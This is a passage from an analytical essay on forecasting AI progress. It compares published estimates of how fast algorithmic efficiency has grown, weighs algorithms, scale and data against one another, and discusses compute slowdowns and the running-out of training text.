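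After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds and installs chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling, capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Faster construction could shorten lead times, but it wouldn't fund spending on that scale.

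*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. It used METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for the longest tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, then after a short adjustment

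g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g_C

where g_Y and g_C are the growth rates of the time horizon and of research compute. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, and a 1% rise in experiment compute eventually raises efficiency by r%. A slowdown therefore acts twice, through smaller training runs and through slower discovery of better algorithms. If compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth halves as well, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen.

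The equation gives steady growth only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether it is on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after correcting for how each model balanced parameters and data. The curves flattened slightly at the top, and the team did not consider the test decisive.

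They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, in which growth stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, AI systems that complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of the growth has to happen after compute slows. If γ declines with scale, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven, and the other delays also grow.

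The most doubtful assumption is that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But the model assumes that AI systems can't do the research themselves and find better algorithms without more chips. If they could, progress could continue through a compute slowdown.

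Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities gives another reason for doubt. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI still uses a single growth rate, fivefold a year, for training compute since 2020. Progress in capabilities seems to have sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, unless the extra compute went into post-training that the main figures leave out.

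## How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Faster progress in algorithms may also explain why capabilities have sped up without a matching rise in compute growth. Researchers have tried to measure that progress since 2020, and their central estimates range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of this spread is noise, but much of it is because researchers are measuring different things.

### Image classifiers

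Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over seven years. That means it halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Their 30-fold figure, which allows for AlexNet's unnecessarily long training, gives a halving time only a month or two longer.

Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years, or growth of only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, she expected slower progress partly because AI may be improving fastest on the things researchers can easily measure. That is a sensible reason to discount a benchmark trend, but most later estimates of the trend itself were well above 1.7-fold a year.

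In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu measured algorithmic progress again on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to test AlexNet. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Their summary for Epoch AI, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, explains why Hernandez and Brown's method is fragile. An early network can reach an easy target accuracy with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the target is hard, the same network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain almost everything. The choice of benchmark and target can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

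### Language models and the equal-laboratories assumption

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They added the calendar to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of release and Y₀ is a reference year. Both penalty terms shrink each year, as if the model had more parameters and more data than it does. Effective data, for example, grows at a rate of b/β a year.

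Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, usually rounded to three. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance over the period than better algorithms had. Anson Ho told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that a lack of good data made their statistical model hard to fit, and that the model doesn't measure progress on practical tasks such as coding.

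Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticises the formula's assumption that efficiency depends only on the date, which implies that all laboratories releasing a model in the same year have equally good algorithms. In reality, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and they choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

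If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to data, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, too low. The opposite error can also occur, because a laboratory with excellent algorithms might lead the field with a modest amount of data while weaker rivals compensate by using more. Data will then seem to help very little, so the estimate of β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

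Whitfill thinks the estimated rate could in theory be too high or too low, but one comparison suggests it is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, β is around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, threefold a year would become about 13% a year.

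Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. If β were 0.28, the value Epoch AI used in the Direct Approach, the factor would be seven. Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and release dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimated progress was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

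Comparing individual models suggests that efficiency has grown faster than 13% a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, from which Ho estimates that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. The newer model may have learned from a larger one's outputs, so this isn't a clean test. Ho still describes Whitfill's objection, in his Epoch AI essay, as potentially devastating for his own paper.

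### Estimates from benchmarks

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so measuring progress on practical tasks requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assigned each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

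They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

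Small errors in the slope k greatly change the estimated growth in efficiency. The slope is 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If b still rose by 0.297 a year, efficiency would grow 4.4-fold a year with the first slope and 12-fold with the second. When Ho and colleagues also recalculated b for each family, they got fourfold and 20-fold, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. They found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to drop it.

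Other ways of fitting the data gave different estimates: 2.7-fold when k was estimated from all the models at once, and 20-fold from a regression on compute and release date. The 2.7-fold figure probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. Including distilled models, which the main analysis leaves out, lowered the central estimate only from six-fold to five-fold.

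Whitfill and colleagues obtained a lower figure from METR's time horizons, as a by-product of forecasting a compute slowdown. In their model, a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. A horizon that doubles every seven months therefore implies that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency must grow 2.7-fold. Using the growth rates in their own sample, they estimated that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

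An advantage of this method is that METR tests finished models on tasks with some economic relevance, so the estimate includes gains from post-training. But the 0.45% figure comes from just two model families, and Ho and colleagues distrusted one of them, Llama 3.1.

### Catch-up progress and the trouble with Grok

The highest estimate is Aaron Scher's, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by Scher's judgement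 of which scores had the best data, was almost 60-fold a year.

Two of Alibaba's models show that such rates do occur. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 47-fold efficiency gain per year.

Fitting a line to only a few models can also give absurd results. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two points would mean that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

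Suppose Grok 4 had used four times as much compute as an efficient developer would have needed at the time. The real improvement over the month would then be 5/4, or 1.25-fold, which is about 15-fold a year. In general, if the first of two models used w times as much compute as necessary and the second came T years later, the apparent yearly rate is too high by a factor of w^(1/T). With w = 4, that factor is 2 for models two years apart, 4 for models one year apart, and about 17 million for models a month apart.

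Grok 3 steepens one of the trends in Scher's data. It was the first model in the sample to score 45 on the index, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. On the trend line, the compute needed to reach that score falls 30,000-fold a year. Without Grok 3, it still falls more than 3,000-fold, so Grok 3 isn't the only reason the figure is so high. The effect is smaller across the whole sample. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that critics consider wasteful, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The median seems the safer of the two figures.

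The sample omits many closed models because their developers rarely publish training compute, and these gaps can also distort the lines. For instance, OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case the line should start lower and fall less steeply. Scher's method also uses the lowest compute estimate at each score, which favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Scher expects catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

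### Catch-up and frontier progress in the data

Even if Scher's figure is right, it can't simply replace the threefold estimate in a forecast of new capabilities. Unlike the first developer to reach a capability, one that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that the result is possible.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes two ways to compare the algorithms of 2020 and 2024. One is to measure how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the 2024 models, and the other is to measure how much less the 2024 algorithms need to match the 2020 models. People regularly do the second experiment when they train small, cheap models, but nobody does the first at full scale. The two results also differ if the gain depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers.

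Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked both at the best models and at the smallest ones that reach a fixed score. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression splits each model's performance into four parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = compute + release period + developer + remainder

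The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The release period captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures one developer's private advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model. Each major developer has its own term, so the regression allows efficiency to differ between them. Whitfill criticized the 2024 study for assuming that all developers are equally efficient.

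DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Whitfill's objection could therefore still apply within a company, if developers use less compute for the models they know how to train well.

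Over the whole window, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The middles of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual gain is roughly 3.5-fold, close to the estimates from loss and time horizons. But the estimate is less reliable than this agreement suggests, because nearly all of the gain appears between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. The regression coefficients also imply very different gains for different groups of models. The gain is only 2.2-fold for all the major developers' models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, but about 50-fold for the larger half of them.

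At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to training compute. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while a remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3, meaning that the model was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

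Algorithms matter much more below the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro had used 10^23.1 FLOP. By the last period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B had passed that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and private technique contributed about equally. Some of this reduction comes from distillation, because Nvidia made Minitron from a larger model whose training isn't included in the 10^21.4 FLOP. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

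Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, shared progress explains a few per cent, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Compute's share is much lower than the frontier figure because the full set is mixed, and many of its small models outperform larger ones.

The frontier figure depends on uncertain compute data. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would have added at most 2.2 to the log-odds at the same slope, which is still most of the increase.

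Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and again found that compute contributed most. But their figure of 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 requires counting all 671 billion of its parameters. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only 37 billion of them, and counting only those gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same slope, compute would then add about 0.5 to the log-odds instead of 1.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. This isn't a full reanalysis, since correcting the other mixture-of-experts models would also change the slope, but it means the check offers little support for the 80 to 90%.

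Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Every model that set a new record on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Mertens and colleagues therefore have good evidence that catch-up progress relied on better methods while frontier progress relied more on compute, but mainly for the years before reasoning models led the frontier.

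### Comparing the estimates

The table gives the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, for Epoch AI | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%); 1.5–64× (90%) in the conference version |
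| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Scher, for MIRI | Catch-up on ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%), around a forecast of 20× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | 2.2–50× over the whole window, depending on the sample |
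| Ho's judgement, for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Several of these figures are close to three, perhaps partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about three published halving times of six, seven and a half, and eight months. Two of them are for gains in training efficiency. The other is for gains in the efficiency of running a model, which the post attributes mostly to distillation.

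Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. The 2024 study of language models excludes it. Later studies use the scores of finished models, which reflect some of the benefit of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. These studies therefore attribute improvements to better algorithms even when they came from spending more compute on reinforcement learning or from a reasoning model that runs longer on each answer. The main published growth rate for post-training efficiency, threefold a year, is an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explanation.

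Ho's early 2026 estimate of tenfold a year is a personal judgement after reviewing the other studies, and he says it might change from one day to the next. He thinks the case for "several times a year" is much stronger than for any particular number, because different methods all allow for rates that fast. He is also uneasy about tenfold because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

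## What the efficiency gains consist of: algorithms, scale and data

If DeepSeek-V3's algorithms don't look a million times better than GPT-2's, something else must account for much of the measured gain. Most yearly rates come from comparing finished models, which shows the size of the multiplier in P2 but not its causes. Researchers who add up the gains from individual innovations get a far smaller total. Some attribute the gap to the growth of compute itself, others to better training data.

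### Taking a transformer apart

The rate Ho and colleagues published in 2024 implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure from its parts. They started with tests in which they swapped single components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for older versions.

The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network applies normalisation, a step that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. Adam, a training procedure that sets the size of each parameter's adjustments separately, saved a factor of 1.67 over the older procedure. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) saved a factor of 1.17. The schedule that shrinks the adjustments during training made a difference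 of less than 5%. Papers that introduce an innovation tend to report larger gains than these, and larger gains than later papers find when they compare it with alternatives.

Multiplying these gains would overstate the total. The whole step from LSTM to modern transformer improved efficiency by only a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Published estimates for innovations the team didn't test add less than another factor of ten. Together these explain a factor of less than 100, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

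### The part that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, to measure how the transformer's efficiency lead grows with compute. In the first version of the paper, the lead was 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 26-fold at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, a modern transformer and one with its components reverted to roughly their 2017 form had almost parallel scaling curves.

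Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the frontier of 2023 on the paper's trend, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold in the revised version of November 2026, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Together they multiply efficiency by about 1,260, and everything else in the reconstruction multiplies it by 2.7. By the paper's formula, Hoffmann and colleagues' balance contributes a factor of about 3.7 for a run of this size, which leaves a factor of roughly 340 for the switch to transformers.

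Very little of the 3,360-fold gain counts towards Cotra's requirements, which assume the methods of 2020. Measured against a 2017-style transformer with the older balance of parameters and data, the gain is about tenfold.

It also means that P2 and P3 are not independent. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how efficiency would have changed if nobody had scaled up. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of compute, but it would have risen only 155-fold with every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, and nearly all of the remaining gain would have come from the one-off switch to transformers. On this account, if compute stalled, most of the rise in efficiency would stop too, whereas a forecaster who extrapolates the two as separate trends would expect efficiency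 to keep rising at its old rate.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* defends the older estimate, pointing out that Ho and colleagues had many models from different years and at different scales. If later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistics should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter concedes that compute and release date rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. An effect of scale could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of time.

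### Five orders of magnitude

The extrapolation is the weak point. Anson Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended a line fitted to tiny models over about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this heroic and adds that the effect of scale might change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the slopes by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25%. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponents, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so the finding that scale matters is more robust than any estimate of how much it matters.

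The curves fit the measured points very closely, but a badly tuned network can also follow a smooth curve, so the fit doesn't show that the LSTMs were well tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and gave up on LSTMs. The team improved its LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by switching off dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising a small dataset. Other improvements of that kind could change the slope. In earlier work, a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, but a 2022 study that included a mixture of the two designs found little difference.

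The factor of 2.7 for everything else is probably too low. It includes a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts, whereas Forethought cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰. These can't both be right about the same design, but either would make the total several times larger. Even the two transformers' nearly parallel curves have slightly different exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real, it doubles the modern design's advantage over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

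The same comment thread lists many techniques from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that the experiments left out. One of them, the Muon training procedure, may double efficiency by itself. A co-author replied that the paper set out to explain progress up to 2023 and that most of these techniques came later. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, estimates that all such improvements since 2018, excluding the transformer and the better balance of parameters and data, have raised efficiency at most tenfold, or about 30% a year.

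### A second attempt at sorting innovations

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly when a lot of compute is used. It estimates a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain from the transformer, based on the translation results in the paper that introduced the architecture. The base transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an older system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger transformer did about as well as a system that had used 50 times its compute. The gains from innovations classed as independent of scale were much smaller, at about 1.7-fold each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation.

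They tested the classification on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, two techniques that reduce the work of relating tokens to one another, made the small model less efficient, multiplying its efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model the multipliers were 0.93 and 0.96, which the team interprets as a benefit that emerges with scale.

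The evidence for that reading is thin. Neither technique clearly beat the baseline. In the larger model, both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should have given a gain of at least one, so the two reported gains are inconsistent with those losses. Three of the innovations that should have been independent of scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the small model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend in either direction. The experiment does support the narrower point that a gain measured on a small model may not carry over to a bigger one.

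### The case for data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Ho credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want the model to do well. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

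Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen3 is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, performed much better than their size would suggest. Distillation counts as data here because a stronger "teacher" model writes the training examples. It alone can cut the compute needed by a factor of 30, excluding the teacher's compute.

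If this is right, some of the measured efficiency gain comes from preparing models for the kinds of tasks that are tested. Llama 2 may well know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts, but nobody tests for that. The gain is real, because a model trained this way is better at things people want, but it is narrower than the effect of multiplying compute, which should improve performance on everything the model could have learned.

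Ho finds the argument plausible but isn't convinced that the numbers support it, since some studies leave out distilled models and still find very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for caution, citing a large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which one new dataset was claimed to give a tenfold gain in efficiency, but most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. However, data explains better than scale why capabilities rose in the year before Ho wrote, in early 2026, without much growth in training compute. An innovation that depends on scale can't produce further gains while the scale stays the same.

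### Old models on new data

The obvious test is to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. A small experiment published in 2026 did this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published training recipe, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was selected from the whole web using a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

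Researchers trained models on different combinations of recipes and data, using the same tokeniser and budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

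The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures seem to fit this conclusion less well. The joint gain from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the components of the transformer, multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the total: 12-fold times 3.7-fold is 44-fold, about three times the joint gain.

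This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's side, but it comes from very small models. The largest training run used about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's compute. Testing a recipe at that size misses much of what model research is for, such as keeping a run stable across thousands of chips. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist of ordinary English questions. A programming test might have reversed the order.

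The advantage of good data may also shrink in larger models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how strictly a developer should filter two large pools of web text, Nemotron-CC and DCLM-RefinedWeb. In both, small runs did best on the top 3% of documents, and larger runs did better with looser filters. The best share to keep grew in proportion to C^0.25 in Nemotron-CC and C^0.14 in DCLM-RefinedWeb, reaching a predicted 30% and 10% respectively at 10²³ FLOP.

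If those two trends continue, a developer would stop filtering Nemotron-CC at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which frontier runs have already passed, but would keep filtering DCLM-RefinedWeb until about 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought's claim that the best filter at large scale is no filter comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). The claim may therefore be right about some collections of text and wrong, for practical purposes, about others.

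### What a loss test cannot show

Gundlach and colleagues explain a factor of 3,360 of the 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5. This remainder is not a reliable estimate of what data contributed, because both figures are based on loss, which measures how well a model predicts one fixed body of text. A model trained on textbooks instead of random web pages may answer far more science questions but predict random web pages no better, or even slightly worse.

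Byrnes makes this point about Ho and colleagues' estimate, and thinks better data could have raised it only slightly. The 22,000-fold gain therefore leaves out most of what data has contributed to performance on practical tasks, and the unexplained remainder doesn't measure that contribution. Benchmark studies include the benefit of data, which may be one reason some of them give faster yearly rates than the loss studies, although they also cover later years and include some post-training gains.

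For a forecaster, P2 therefore involves at least two multipliers. The one measured on loss is closer to what the scaling laws describe, while the one measured on tasks is closer to what people care about. A forecast that took the requirement from one and the growth rate from the other would mix units.

### Is synthetic data data?

Byrnes counts synthetic data and distillation as data, but a commenter on his post objects that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero generated all its training games by playing itself, and hardly anyone would credit its success to data collection. Human-written exercises for reinforcement learning are a mixed case, because they were useless for this purpose until someone invented the training method. Another commenter makes the same objection about filtering, arguing that the improvement from FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of educational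 web pages, is algorithmic because a program selected the documents.

I don't think the label can be settled, and a forecast doesn't need it to be.

Each kind of gain depends on different resources. Distillation needs a stronger teacher model, so it can't advance the frontier by itself. Hiring experts to write examples costs money, and the cost recurs with every new skill. Filtering needs a stock of human text to select from. Self-play needs compute and a task with a clear winner. A single growth rate for algorithmic efficiency combines all of these gains, although they could slow down at different times.

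### nanochat, a worked example

Byrnes applies his categories to nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's account, training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, about 1/600 as much. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

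| Source of the saving | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and set-up | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the hardware figure is based on a measurement, Epoch AI's finding that a dollar buys about 30% more FLOP each year. The other figures are his guesses at factors that multiply to 600, and he says he didn't check them in detail and has never trained a language model. Still, his 5× for algorithms and 8× for data are not far from the 3.7× and 12× of the crossing experiment, which covers nearly the same years and also uses small models and practical tasks. Anyone could check his guesses, since nanochat is public and cheap enough to retrain on older text.

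The optimisation row doesn't belong in effective compute, because optimisation makes the same number of operations run faster. Without that row, the gains from algorithms and data come to 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is well below most of the estimates for language models, though it concerns a capability from 2019 and an inexpensive model.

Optimisation is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outside analyst who assumes steady utilisation has already counted it as growth in compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that something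 like this double counting explains the figure. A commenter's figures are consistent with that suspicion, showing that utilisation in well-documented large runs has stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019 despite engineers' work to improve it.

### Running out of text

Most of the datasets in the crossing experiment are different selections from the same public archive of web pages, and developers can improve a model only so many times by choosing again from those pages.

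In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that AI developers would run out of high-quality text, probably before 2026. In 2024 they predicted a later date, partly because filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and other curated sources, and partly because developers can usefully train models on the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

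The scaling laws allow a rough check on those dates. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size in two and a half years, at about the start of 2028. Developers would need 300 trillion tokens sooner if they train small models far past the 20-token ratio, and later if they spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

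The 2022 date has passed without an obvious halt in progress. That doesn't show that text is plentiful, because the leading companies no longer publish what they train on and have turned to synthetic data. How far synthetic text can replace new human text at the frontier is unknown, and neither the experiments on small transformers nor the crossing experiment tested it. If synthetic text works poorly, pre-training would lose one of its main sources of efficiency even as companies kept adding chips, and a forecast that extrapolates a single multiplier would miss the slowdown.

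## Compute spent after pre-training

If good text runs out, a developer can still use more compute later, on reinforcement learning during post-training or on longer reasoning when the model answers a question. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was its first model built around both. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute for initial training still helps. This complicates P1, the premise that capability rises predictably with training compute.

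### Where the compute goes

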